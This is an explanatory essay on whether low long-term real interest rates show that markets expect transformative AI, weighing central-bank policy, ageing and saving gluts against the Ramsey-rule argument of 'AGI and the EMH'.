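# Monetary policy, demographics and safe-asset demand as objections to reading AGI timelines from interest rates

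## The argument from low real rates and what the objection disputes

Interest rates on long-term government bonds depend partly on what savers expect of the next few decades. If investors expected artificial intelligence to transform the economy or end human life soon, those rates should be high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 online essay, *AGI and the EMH*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the view that market prices already reflect the information available to investors. Because long-term rates were low, *AGI and the EMH* concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years or the bond market was badly wrong. It defined transformative AI as AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution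 did.

Critics answered that central banks, ageing populations and demand for safe bonds move long-term rates so much that a low rate is weak evidence about AI. The strength of this objection depends on how much AI expectations should affect rates, and whether the other forces remain constant when those expectations change.

### Why expected AI should raise real rates

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. If someone lends $100 for a year at 4% while prices rise by 3%, the real rate is 1%, and the $104 they get back buys about 1% more than the original $100 did. Nobody knows in advance what inflation will be over 30 years, so an ordinary bond does not show what real return its buyers expect. Inflation-linked bonds, called TIPS in the US, give an approximate measure. The government raises their payments in line with consumer prices, so the yield (the annual return a buyer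 locks in at today's price) is already net of inflation. When more people want a bond, they bid up its price, and its yield falls because the same future payments are now a smaller return on that price. TIPS yields also include some compensation for risk and for the difficulty of selling the bonds quickly, so they track real rates imperfectly.

Real rates balance the people who want to save against the people who want to borrow. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to put money aside now and more reason to borrow against their future income, and lenders can charge more. Expecting extinction works in the same direction, since there is no point in saving for a year that nobody will live to see. Chow and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose there is a 50% chance that humanity is gone next year, and the real rate is zero. Someone who borrows $10 then expects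 to repay $5 on average, because half the time nobody is left to repay. Borrowing stops being a bargain only when the rate reaches 100% and the $10 loan costs $20 to pay off. (Share prices lack this property: extinction makes shares worthless while growth may push them up, which is one reason the authors look at bonds.)

Economists compress all this into the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real rate and g is expected growth. Time discounting, ρ, is how much less people value the future than the present, partly because they might die first. The smoothing parameter, σ, is how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. The 2023 post sets ρ at 0.01 and σ at 1. Growth of 2% then gives a real rate of 1% + 2% = 3%, and growth of 30%, the post's threshold for an AI-driven explosion, gives 31%. Extinction risk enters through ρ, so a constant 5% annual chance of extinction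 would add about five percentage points to the real rate.

### Rates and growth in the data

The US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and was below zero as late as March. In autumn 2021 the UK sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. None of the real rates in the paper's data had ever exceeded 5%.

To show that real rates follow growth, the post plots the yield on inflation-linked bonds against the economy's average growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. The data start in 1985 for the UK, in the 1990s for Canada and Australia, and in 1999 for the US. Higher yields tend to go with faster later growth. On the fitted line, a 10-year US real rate of 1.6% corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, far below 30%, though the authors describe this as reading the line "far too seriously".

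The paper acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The dots overlap in time (the decade after 2000 shares nine years with the decade after 2001), growth in the four countries moves together, and the plots do not show that growth caused the rates. The paper also concedes that population growth slowed, retirements lengthened and populations aged over the same years. A second plot covers 39 rich countries since 1954, but it compares rates and growth without adjusting either for inflation, and the paper relies on it less.

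An academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), followed in November. It replaced later growth with expected growth, because the theory is about expectations. The growth data were 10-year forecasts from surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, and bond yields were adjusted for the risk of government default. Among inflation-linked bonds, an extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In the larger sample, which used ordinary yields minus forecast inflation, the figure was about 0.2. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish put more trust in regressions that compare changes in rates with changes in expected growth. Those coefficients were also positive, and they estimate σ directly. The average across all the regressions was 0.53, about half the value in the post. (The draft writes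 the parameter as its reciprocal, 1/σ.) With σ at 0.53, a jump from 2% to 30% growth raises the real rate by about 15 points instead of 28. That is still an enormous increase, but the headline number depends heavily on the value assumed for σ.

The same regressions also support the critics. Expected growth explains at most 27% of the variation in the level of real rates and at most 10% of the variation in their changes. The draft acknowledges that "much else seems to be contributing" to the movement of rates, but it treats these other factors mostly in theory. For instance, when people face income risks that they cannot insure against, they save a bit more, which in the simplest case adds a negative term to the Ramsey rule. The real rate is then lower at any given growth rate, but an extra point of growth still raises it by as much as before. Models with overlapping generations add a term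 that depends on population growth, and the real rate still responds to economic growth. The draft admits two exceptions. Faster growth would not raise rates if people cared only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or if new products kept extra spending as valuable as ever, although extinction risk would still raise them.

By December 2024 the paper had been retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, and it now concluded from the cross-country data that higher growth expectations cause higher long-term real rates, contrary to other recent findings.

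A commenter on *AGI and the EMH* cited the Bank of England's 800-year series of real interest rates, the work of the economic historian Paul Schmelzing, as evidence that real rates and growth are negatively related. Real rates drifted down over the centuries, while growth rose from almost nothing to a few per cent a year. The post's authors replied in the comments that the series measures expected inflation and default risk badly. Historical studies typically project expected inflation from past inflation, which can be inaccurate even in modern data. The academic draft shows that in September 2023 this method would have forecast US inflation of 3.7% for the coming year, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Default risk matters because a bond that might default has to offer a higher yield, and the series shows real rates spiking during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason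 to fear that governments would not repay.

This answers the spikes well but the 800-year trend less well. For the trend, the draft suggests that governments became safer borrowers, and it also cites work arguing that people became more patient (a lower ρ). Either would reconcile the trend with the Ramsey rule. But if greater patience caused the decline, then something other than growth moved real rates a long way, which is roughly what the critics say happens. Setting the old series aside also leaves only a few decades of data from inflation-linked bonds, and no country in the plots came close to the growth rates in question during that period.

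### How large a rise the model predicts

The Ramsey calculation assumes that everyone knows 30% growth is coming. The post also models a more realistic case, in which the arrival of transformative AI is uncertain. The economy grows at 1.8% a year by default, and each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives. If it does, there is a 15% chance of human extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The main run uses yearly probabilities from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052.

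Cotra's probabilities together imply about a 37% chance that no transformative AI arrives in 30 years. In the remaining cases, the bondholder is either dead or so rich that the payout hardly matters. Buyers would therefore pay only a little over 37% of what a 30-year bond would otherwise be worth to them, which adds roughly three percentage points to its annual yield. Because the payout matters little in either case, the predicted rate depends mostly on how likely transformative AI is and how soon it arrives, and much less on whether it turns out well. Moving the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% raises the predicted 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

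The post reports the predicted rise for several sets of beliefs. The last column subtracts that rise from the market rate of 1.6%, giving what the real rate would be without any AI effect if investors held those beliefs.

| Chance of transformative AI in investors' minds | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) | Rate without AI needed to match the observed 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
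| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 | 1.1% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 | about −1.4% |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 | −4.9% |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 | −11.4% |

With no chance of AI, the model gives a rate of 2.8%, which was already 1.2 percentage points above the market rate. Chow and colleagues call this overestimate a known problem with such simple models, which leave out, among other things, precautionary saving (saving more because the future might turn out badly). Including it would lower the rate. They therefore rely on the difference between the model's rate with Cotra's probabilities (5.9%) and its rate without AI (2.8%), reasoning that including the omitted factors would lower both rates about equally.

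The errors should cancel out in the comparison inside the model, but not when someone compares the model with the market, because nobody observes what the rate would be without AI. The 1.6% rate at the end of 2022 could have included no AI effect, or it could have been a rate that would otherwise have been 0.5%, raised by a 20% chance of AGI by 2043.

### Forces that hide an AI effect

The objection comes in two forms that people often run together. In one, some force unrelated to AI lowers the level of real rates and hides an AI effect that is really there. In the other, a force reacts to AI expectations themselves and cancels the effect. (Commenters also objected that bond traders do not think about AI at all, and that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity dies. Those are different objections, about whether AI beliefs reach the price in the first place.)

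The table shows how much of an AI-driven rise in real rates other forces could hide. Without AI, a force that lowers real rates by one point would bring the 30-year rate from 1.6% to 0.6%. If investors then come to see a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, the rate rises to 1.7%, and an observer would conclude that nothing had happened. If they instead see a 50% chance within five years, the rate rises to 13.6%, which no one would miss. To hide a belief that strong, ordinary forces would have to push the rate without AI to around −11%, but the lowest long-term real rate the post mentions is the UK's −2.4%.

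One-point movements are common, and economists often cannot explain them. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the neutral rate, the real short-term rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slumps. Many estimates of it for the US have risen by about a point since 2020. They added up the changes in market-based estimates over three-day windows around major news. Budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise. Estimates fell around AI releases and Federal Reserve meetings, so neither accounted for any of the rise. They call the rise a puzzle, but acknowledge that their sample is short and that they may have picked the wrong events. An unexplained rise of one point is about as large as the whole effect on real rates expected from a 20% chance of AGI by 2043. The post itself describes a larger move, a two-point rise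 in the US 30-year real rate during 2022, and gives inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy as much likelier causes than AI.

Their general reply to all such forces is that an increase in growth to 30% a year would "drown out the impact of any other factors". This seems right against a confident forecast of imminent transformative AI. It is much less convincing against a modest probability, because the market then prices only a chance of 30% growth, and the effects in the table's top two rows are small enough for other factors to hide. Their own robustness check also suggests this. Adding a 20% chance that the economy stops growing by 2053 shrank the rise under Cotra's probabilities from about 3 points to 2.1.

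Halperin has since stated the claim in a form that fits these numbers better. On the podcast Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, in 2025, he said he doubted that models of interest rates predict much in general, and that this was why he looked for "giant changes". In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from March of that year, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years, and attributed the rise since the pandemic probably to monetary policy. Growth of 5% would be hard to read out of interest rates, he said, whereas rates that low do speak against 30% growth arriving soon. (A rate of 2.75% almost exactly matches the model's figure for a world without AI. Given how far apart the two were in 2022, it would be a mistake to make much of that.)

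### Forces that cancel it

A cancelling force is harder to bound because it can grow along with the effect it offsets, and the table does not measure it. If fear or hope about AI leads investors to buy more bonds, or leads a central bank to hold rates down, a strong enough reaction could cancel a 13-point effect as well as a one-point effect. The reply that AI would outweigh other factors does not address this possibility, because it assumes those factors stay constant.

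In at least one formal model, AI raises growth but lowers the safe interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models an economy of people in different financial positions facing AI that can automate most human labour. Growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the real return on a safe asset falls to near zero, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. With the post's numbers, the Ramsey rule predicts that the safe rate would rise from 3% to 12%, so in this model the reaction to AI more than offsets a rise of about nine points. This is one model under one set of assumptions, and 11% growth is well short of 30%, but it shows that the direction of the effect is open to dispute as well as its size.

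Market behaviour around AI news gives the cancelling form some support. Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on TIPS, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In Christensen and Rudebusch's data, the declines around AI releases in the first half of this decade add up to between 0.23 and 0.35 points, depending on the estimate. If each release had only made investors think rapid growth or extinction more likely, with no offsetting effect, yields should have risen. A reaction like the one in Maresca's model could explain the fall. Alternatively, investors may have expected more from the new models and lowered their estimate of future growth when they were disappointed. Bond yields alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

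## Whether central banks could keep long-term real rates low

Central banks respond to bond yields, so monetary policy might cancel the effect of AI expectations on them. A commenter on *AGI and the EMH*, who traded global interest rates for a large hedge fund, agreed that nobody in that market was discussing an AI-driven surge in growth, but thought yields would probably stay low even if the idea caught on. The trader argued that if investors came to expect a boom ten years away and long-term yields jumped, mortgages and business loans would become expensive years before anyone had the extra income, and the economy would slump. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has to aim for full employment and 2% inflation, so it would cut its interest rate and, if necessary, buy bonds until yields came back down. "The Fed's ammo is essentially unlimited," the trader wrote, and anyone who had bet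 on higher rates would lose money.

Two readers replied to the trader, but neither they nor the post's authors took up the point about the Fed.

### From the overnight rate to a 30-year bond

The Fed controls the overnight rate, at which banks lend to each other. Someone with money to invest for 30 years can buy a 30-year bond or keep lending overnight, so the bond has to pay roughly the average overnight rate investors expect over those 30 years. It usually also pays a term premium, the extra yield investors ask for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. Subtracting expected inflation from the bond's yield gives the 30-year real yield.

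A cut in the overnight rate does little to a 30-year yield unless investors expect it to last. If the Fed keeps the rate three points lower than it otherwise would for two years, the average overnight rate over 30 years falls by only 0.2 points. Bond purchases work mainly through the term premium. The Fed buys long-term bonds with newly created bank reserves, which raises their prices and lowers their yields. Large purchases may also convince investors that the overnight rate will stay low for longer.

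If everyone knew that 30% growth would begin in ten years, the Ramsey rule, with the post's numbers, would put the one-year real rate at 3% for the first decade and 31% for the next two. A 30-year bond would then yield about 22%. Today's overnight rate has little effect on that yield. To bring it back to 3%, the Fed would have to persuade investors that it will hold the overnight rate 28 percentage points below the rule's level through twenty years of explosive growth, or buy the bonds itself.

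### The cost in inflation

The Fed could buy long-term bonds to hold down their yields. But when people expect to become rich, high long-term yields discourage them from borrowing and spending now. If the Fed lowers those yields, these people can borrow for 30 years at 3%. The economy cannot yet produce what they want to buy, so prices rise. The neutral rate on long loans has gone up, and keeping rates below neutral causes inflation. The 2% target that the trader cites would then require the Fed to stop buying.

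In 1942 the Federal Reserve began capping long-term Treasury yields at about 2.5% so that the US government could finance the war cheaply. The cap lasted nine years, which shows that a determined central bank can hold down long-term yields. But consumer prices rose by about 14% in 1947, after wartime price controls ended. When inflation returned during the Korean War, the Fed and the Treasury agreed to abandon the policy.

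Holding rates below neutral should also lead investors to expect high inflation, which would widen the gap between the yields on ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. At the end of 2022, the ordinary 30-year Treasury bond yielded about 4% and the inflation-linked one 1.6%, a gap of about 2.4 percentage points. Investors thus expected inflation close to the Fed's target (the gap also includes some compensation for risk). This is hard to reconcile with the Fed suppressing a large effect of AI on interest rates.

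The trader's scenario avoids this problem if higher yields reduce borrowing before anyone starts to spend more. This could happen if bond investors believed in the boom and most households did not. A couple who expect an ordinary income will not take out a mortgage at 12%, and the few believers cannot spend enough to make up for all such couples. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (2023), a reply to the post, similarly argues that an investor who expects transformative AI soon can spend more, but that it would take tens of millions of people doing so to move interest rates. Until that many people spend more, the Fed could cut rates without causing inflation. It would not need to bring the 30-year yield all the way back down, because it only needs to return total spending to normal, and cheaper short-term loans might be enough.

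Borrowing could also fall if companies expect AI to make their investments obsolete. James Miller, commenting on a blog post about the same argument, imagined a company that drops its plan to borrow for a factory after a breakthrough convinces its managers that AI will make the factory obsolete in five years. If enough companies do this, the neutral rate falls, and a central bank that cuts rates is only responding to that fall.

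The trader had a further reason to expect little pressure on rates. Software that costs nothing to copy does not need the large up-front investment that humanoid robots would, so companies would not have to borrow much to get the growth. That argument now looks wrong. JPMorgan estimated that AI-related investment added 1.1 percentage points to US growth in the first half of 2025, more than consumer spending did (Fortune, 2025). Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, said he did not think data-centre construction was "especially interest sensitive" (quoted in InvestorPlace's *The Fed Cut Rates, But AI Still Calls the Shots*). If he was right, higher yields would do little to slow AI investment and would mostly hurt other borrowers, such as home buyers. The trader's slump therefore remains possible, but the heavy demand for capital pushes the neutral rate up.

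### What Halperin said about monetary policy

Halperin did answer other commenters on monetary policy. One argued that the Fed could never create enough money for 30% real growth plus 2% inflation, and that a nominal interest rate of 5% with prices falling by 25% a year was more likely. Halperin replied, in the discussion of the post by Chow and colleagues, that this was still a real rate of 30%, which made the Fed's response "totally irrelevant". That rebuts the commenter, in whose scenario the Fed affects only how a given real rate divides between the nominal rate and inflation. It does not answer the trader, who argued that the Fed can push the real rate itself away from neutral for a while.

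Another commenter noticed that falling prices could distort measured real yields. A US inflation-linked bond repays at least its original face value even if prices have fallen since it was issued. If AI made goods much cheaper, buyers would pay extra for that guarantee, and the quoted real yield would understate the true real return. Halperin called this very interesting but said he would bet against it, because central banks have a fairly good record of keeping inflation stable and want to avoid deflation. UK inflation-linked bonds have no such guarantee, so this effect cannot explain why their yields were so low in 2021.

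### How far policy has moved long-term real rates

Samuel Hanson and Jeremy Stein, in *Monetary Policy and Long-Term Real Rates* (2015), studied how bond yields changed around the Fed's policy announcements. When the two-year Treasury yield rose by one percentage point, the real rate that investors could lock in for lending ten years later rose by 0.42 points. This is surprisingly large, since in standard models monetary policy cannot affect real rates once prices have had time to adjust. Hanson and Stein attribute the effect to the term premium. When short-term rates fall, some investors buy longer bonds to keep up their income, which pushes long-term yields down.

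In *High-Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality* (2018), Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson found that surprises in Fed announcements moved real rates much less ten years ahead than two years ahead. They measured yields in a 30-minute window around each announcement, which keeps out most other news. A surprise that raised the one-year yield by one percentage point raised real rates two years ahead by about as much, but real rates ten years ahead by only about 0.1 points. Professional forecasters also raised their growth forecasts after a surprise tightening. Investors may therefore read a rate rise partly as a sign that the Fed thinks the economy is strong, in which case some of the measured effect comes from growth expectations.

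Even if Hanson and Stein's larger figure is applied generously to the whole 30-year yield, it limits how large a rise in long-term rates the Fed could offset. To offset the three-point rise that the post predicts from Cotra's probabilities, the two-year yield would need a surprise fall of about seven points, but it was only about 4.4% at the end of 2022. Offsetting the 1.1-point rise from a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 would take a fall of about 2.6 points, which is drastic but possible.

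Estimates for bond purchases support the same conclusion. Joseph Gagnon and colleagues estimated in *Large-Scale Asset Purchases by the Federal Reserve* (2010) that the Fed's purchases of roughly $1.7 trillion of mortgage and government bonds after the 2008 financial crisis lowered the term premium on 10-year bonds by 0.3 to 1 percentage point. If the effect scaled proportionally, a three-point reduction would take $5 trillion to $17 trillion of purchases, and the post puts all privately held Treasury debt at about $17 trillion. The extrapolation is crude. A promise to buy without limit could work with fewer purchases, but only if investors believed the Fed would keep the promise while prices rose.

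These studies measure responses to single announcements, but two others look at longer periods and give the critics more support. Sebastian Hillenbrand's *The Fed and the Secular Decline in Interest Rates* (2025) finds that the whole decline in long-term US Treasury yields since 1980 occurred in three-day windows around Fed meetings, while movements on all other days cancelled out. He attributes this to investors learning from the Fed's statements where it thinks rates are heading in the long run. The Fed would then have informed investors about a decline that had other causes, but the same pattern could arise if the Fed's beliefs were mistaken and investors followed them.

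Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, go further in *Why So Low for So Long?* (2017). Using data for 19 countries since 1870, they found no reliable link between real rates and the forces that should drive saving and investment, including growth and ageing. Lasting shifts in real rates instead coincided with changes of monetary regime, such as the end of the gold standard. If monetary regimes do drive real rates for decades, the link between growth and rates that the post relies on is weak. But like the 800-year series, most of these real rates rest on estimates of past inflation expectations, and regime changes often coincide with wars or crises that could themselves move rates. Growth in these countries also varied far too little to test how 30% growth would affect real rates.

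### How far ahead bond traders look

The trader also argued that, whatever the Fed does, rates markets do not price events more than a year or two ahead, even when everyone knows the date. The trader's examples were contentious elections in Italy and France and the feared computer failures at the start of 2000. Most traders do not plan beyond a year or two, and a pandemic, a war or a large terrorist attack could ruin a ten-year bet, however sound the reasoning.

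Explosive growth would permanently change the return on a 30-year bond, whereas even a dramatic election may affect yields for only a few months, so an election is a poor comparison. Still, a trader who plans to sell a bond next year cares mostly about what the next buyer will believe. The post's authors replied to similar comments that this reasoning would rule out any bet on a market correcting its mistake, and that government bond markets are among the most liquid and well-functioning ever to exist. They also named investors who expect AGI, such as the fund manager Cathie Wood. But if investors do have such short horizons, low yields mean only that they do not expect other investors to take transformative AI seriously within the next year or two. That would be a much weaker finding than the post's conclusion about the next 30 to 50 years.

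Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader, took a similar view in *On AI and Interest Rates* (2023). He argued that almost nobody in the market had considered AI's effect on interest rates and rejected it, and that the few who believed in it had better trades available, such as shares in companies that would profit from AI. He expected the market to react slowly at every step, and said he would be very surprised if it had priced in enough of AI's impact by the end of 2024. In 2021 he had taken out a 30-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5%, partly because of AI, though he thought the deal was absurdly good anyway. Someone with no opinion on AI could have made the same trade, which is part of why it is hard to infer beliefs from rates.

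Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected that nobody can forecast the Fed well enough for this kind of argument. Someone who knew in January 2020 that a pandemic was coming could have made money by betting on market volatility. But Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had predicted the sequence that followed: a crash, a delayed response from the Fed, an even steeper recovery in share prices and then high inflation. He suggested that readers guess how a fund of long-dated inflation-linked Treasury bonds had moved during the pandemic, then check the chart. His objection is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts of yields, and an equally good reason to distrust the trader's confidence that the Fed would succeed in keeping long-term real rates low.

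### Real yields since 2022

The US 30-year real yield rose from −0.4% at the start of 2022 to the 2.75% that Halperin cited in March 2026. This rise of just over three points is about what the post's model predicts from Cotra's probabilities, but there are more ordinary explanations for it than investors adopting her forecast. The starting yield was unusually low after two years of pandemic policy, and the post describes the 1.6% reached at the end of 2022 as roughly the level before Covid. The Fed then raised rates 11 times between March 2022 and July 2023, according to Extel Insights' *AI’s Surprising Impact on Interest Rates*. The post includes this tightening in its explanation of the 2022 rise, which it attributes to higher short-term real rates and extra compensation for holding long bonds.

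The Fed's later rate cuts are better evidence on the trader's claim. Between September and December 2024 it cut the overnight rate by one percentage point, and by mid-January the 10-year yield had risen by about as much. In October 2025 the consultancy Capital Economics, in *Key questions answered on AI and the US economic outlook* (2025), expected AI investment to keep growth above its sustainable pace and inflation above 2%, and expected the Fed to cut anyway. The Fed did cut in December, and announced it would buy $40 billion of Treasury bills, which mature within a year, over 30 days, according to XTB's *The Fed vs. AI* (2025). The purchases were meant to keep banks supplied with reserves, not to lower long-term yields. Three months later the 30-year real yield was at its highest in at least two decades. Rate cuts during an AI investment boom did not bring it down, although the Fed was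 not trying to force it down.

Economists disagree about how much of the rise to attribute to policy. Halperin attributes it to monetary policy, but that fits poorly with the fall in neutral-rate estimates that Christensen and Rudebusch found around Fed meetings. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring changes around meetings, because much of the news that changes expected policy arrives between them. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at Interactive Brokers, reported in March that investors had given up on US rate cuts since fighting began in the Persian Gulf. The overnight rate they expected for December had risen by 0.55 points. A study of Fed meetings would miss most of a change like that. On the other hand, a few years of tight policy can't easily explain a three-point rise in a 30-year average unless the term premium rose too.

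Since then, AI's effect on the neutral rate has become part of the debate over monetary policy. Kevin Warsh, while President Trump's nominee to lead the Fed, argued that AI would raise productivity so much that the economy could grow fast without inflation. According to Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026), this would tend to justify lower interest rates than such growth would normally call for. The economist Paul Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*, accepts that faster productivity growth reduces inflation, all else equal, but thinks it would probably require higher rates. The asset manager PIMCO, in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, thinks AI could lower the neutral rate for some years through precautionary saving and better public finances, even if it raises growth in the long run.

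The 1990s provide evidence for both sides. In the mid-1990s, Fed officials wanted to raise rates because unemployment had fallen below the level they thought safe, but the chair, Alan Greenspan, resisted. Fortune's *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026) uses this precedent to argue against treating every sign of pressure from AI investment as a reason to tighten, since higher rates can also discourage firms from developing new technology. Yet real rates rose during that decade's productivity boom, as Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, points out. They rose even though Greenspan was willing to tolerate fast growth, and that boom was tiny compared with the one in the post.

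## Ageing populations and thrifty savers

Ageing affects interest rates far more slowly than monetary policy does. If savings earn no interest, someone who works for 40 years, retires for 10 and wants to spend the same amount every year has to save a fifth of their earnings. A 20-year retirement requires a third. When most people save more, they bid up the prices of bonds and other assets, and returns fall. *AGI and the EMH* cites evidence from Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy that raised life expectancy also led people to save more. The post uses this evidence to argue that a higher risk of death reduces saving, but the evidence supports the critics' point about longer lives equally well.

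Slower population growth mostly reduces borrowing. A growing workforce needs new houses, offices and machines, and people borrow to pay for them. When the workforce stops growing, much of that borrowing disappears, while the large older generations still own what they saved for retirement. Total saving also rises when incomes grow fastest in countries where people save a lot. In 2017 private consumption was 39% of output in China and 68% in the US, so as China's share of world income grows, the world saves more even if no country's saving rate changes.

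Most models predict that ageing lowers returns, because retired people spend their savings slowly, and an old population can save little each year and still own a great deal of wealth for each worker. Some economists, including Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan in *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020), expect ageing to raise rates eventually as retired people spend their savings.

### Benzell's simulation

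The economist Seth Benzell objected in the comments that the post had ignored a "savings glut" from a growing, thrifty Asian middle class, which had been pushing interest rates down for decades. He argued that the world's average ρ in the Ramsey rule falls as more income goes to thrifty middle-aged Asians. He cited his own simulation, in which the world interest rate in 2050 is lower than today's even if automation runs at five times its historical pace, but almost 50% higher if it runs at ten times.

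The simulation in *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) divides the world into 17 regions, with births, deaths and migration following UN forecasts. People work, save for retirement, and then live off their savings and a state pension. Money moves freely between regions, so there is a single world interest rate. Automation means new technology that gives capital (machines, buildings and software) a larger share of output and workers a smaller one. Firms in each region adopt it only if it raises their output.

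The world rate starts at 6.0% in 2017. The rate in 2050 depends on the pace of automation:

| Pace of automation | Capital's share of US output in 2050 | World rate in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| None after 2017 | 34% | 2.8% |
| Historical | 37% | 3.2% |
| 2 times historical | 40% | 3.7% |
| 5 times historical | 48% | 5.7% |
| 10 times historical | 62% | 8.7% |

Benzell quoted the results correctly, although with automation at five times its historical pace, the interest rate ends only slightly below where it started. Without automation, it falls by 3.2 percentage points, about as much as Cotra's probabilities would raise the 30-year real rate in the post's model. Benzell and colleagues attribute the fall to ageing and to high saving in China and India, whose share of the world economy is growing. In the same scenario, China's share of the world's assets rises from 17% in 2017 to 36% in 2050.

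The effect on a 30-year bond would be smaller, because if the rate fell steadily, its average over 30 years would be about 1.5 points below the 2017 level. The model's rate is an after-tax return on capital, which is usually well above the yield on a safe bond (the US 30-year real yield was about 1% in 2017). The model leaves out investment risk, so it can't show whether the return on capital and the safe yield would move together.

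Even the simulation's fastest scenario is much milder than the 30% annual growth in the post. US output in 2050 is 115% higher than without automation, which works out to growth of about 5% a year. The simulation therefore shows only that savers could absorb a large but fairly ordinary wave of automation. Benzell wrote that he had not yet simulated how current interest rates would react if everyone learned that automation would surge, or that everyone would die, in 30 years, but he offered to try.

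In *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) use an updated version of the model to compare the effects of the UN's 2017 and 2024 population forecasts. The 2024 forecast has about 400 million fewer people in China in 2100, but this lowers the world rate that year by only 0.3 percentage points, from 1.9% to 1.6%. Under the same forecast, automation at ten times the historical pace raises the 2100 rate to 6.1%. So in Benzell's own model, fast automation affects the interest rate much more than even a drastic revision of the population forecast.

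### Whether ρ can fall below zero

Halperin replied that the post was about the extreme scenarios at the end of Benzell's comment, and he gave a rough upper limit for the effect of demographics. If ageing and thrift work only by lowering ρ from the post's 0.01, and ρ cannot fall below zero, they can lower the real rate by at most one percentage point, whatever the growth rate. A three-point rise from AI would then still appear as a rise of at least two points.

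Benzell saw no reason why ρ should stop at zero. People may prefer to do more of their spending in retirement, or save because they expect high taxes and costs when they are old. He gave an example in which a person values consumption in youth and old age as

log C_young + 2 log C_old

Suppose this person earns income only in youth. If both periods had equal weight, they would save half of it. Because old age counts double, they save two thirds. With logarithmic utility, the interest rate does not affect these shares, because a higher rate makes saving more rewarding but also means people need to save less, and the two effects cancel. If the periods are 30 years apart, the double weight corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3% a year. Using that instead of 1% in the Ramsey rule lowers the real rate by 3.3 points, which would offset the entire rise predicted from Cotra's probabilities.

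That probably overstates the effect, because the Ramsey rule describes a single saver who lives forever. In the simplest model with separate generations, the savings of the young become the capital that the next generation works with. If workers save a share s of their wages, capital receives a share α of output, and machines last one generation, then in an economy that isn't growing each unit of capital returns

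R = α / (s(1 − α))

Raising s from one half to two thirds lowers R by a quarter, or about one percentage point a year over 30 years. Halperin's figure is about right for this example, though partly by luck, because people in the generational model could save even more.

Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, argued that a saver who lives forever and has a negative ρ would never consume anything, because each year would matter more to them than the one before and it would always be better to wait. The economist Philip Trammell replied that ρ only has to be at least r(1 − σ). With σ above 1, an extra dollar loses value so quickly as people get richer that waiting eventually stops being worth it, even if ρ is slightly negative. For example, with σ at 1.5 and a real rate of 2%, ρ could be as low as −1%.

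With the post's σ of 1, Trammell's formula gives a minimum ρ of exactly zero, so Halperin's limit is correct for the model he was using. With σ at 0.53, the average estimate in the later academic draft, the limit is tighter, and ρ could not fall below about 0.9% at 2% growth. Benzell answered that he had meant people with finite lives, which the post's model doesn't handle well. Ageing matters because people retire and die, so this seems to settle the technical question in Benzell's favour, but the size of the effect has to be estimated from data.

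### Estimates of the effect

Most estimates are a little above Halperin's limit. Etienne Gagnon, Benjamin Johannsen and David López-Salido of the Federal Reserve, in *Understanding the New Normal* (2016), estimated that demographic change had lowered US real rates by about 1.25 percentage points since 1980. Carlos Carvalho, Andrea Ferrero and Fernanda Nechio, in *Demographics and Real Interest Rates* (2016), estimated that it lowered them by 1.5 points in rich countries between 1990 and 2014, mostly because people were living longer.

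In *On Secular Stagnation in the Industrialized World* (2019), Łukasz Rachel and Lawrence Summers considered all the forces on saving and investment together and found that the neutral rate in rich countries had fallen by at least three percentage points over a generation. They suggested that it might have fallen by as much as seven points since the 1970s if government debt, state pensions and public health insurance had not grown. Much of that decline is unrelated to ageing, but it shows that private saving and investment can move rates by several points without anyone thinking about AI.

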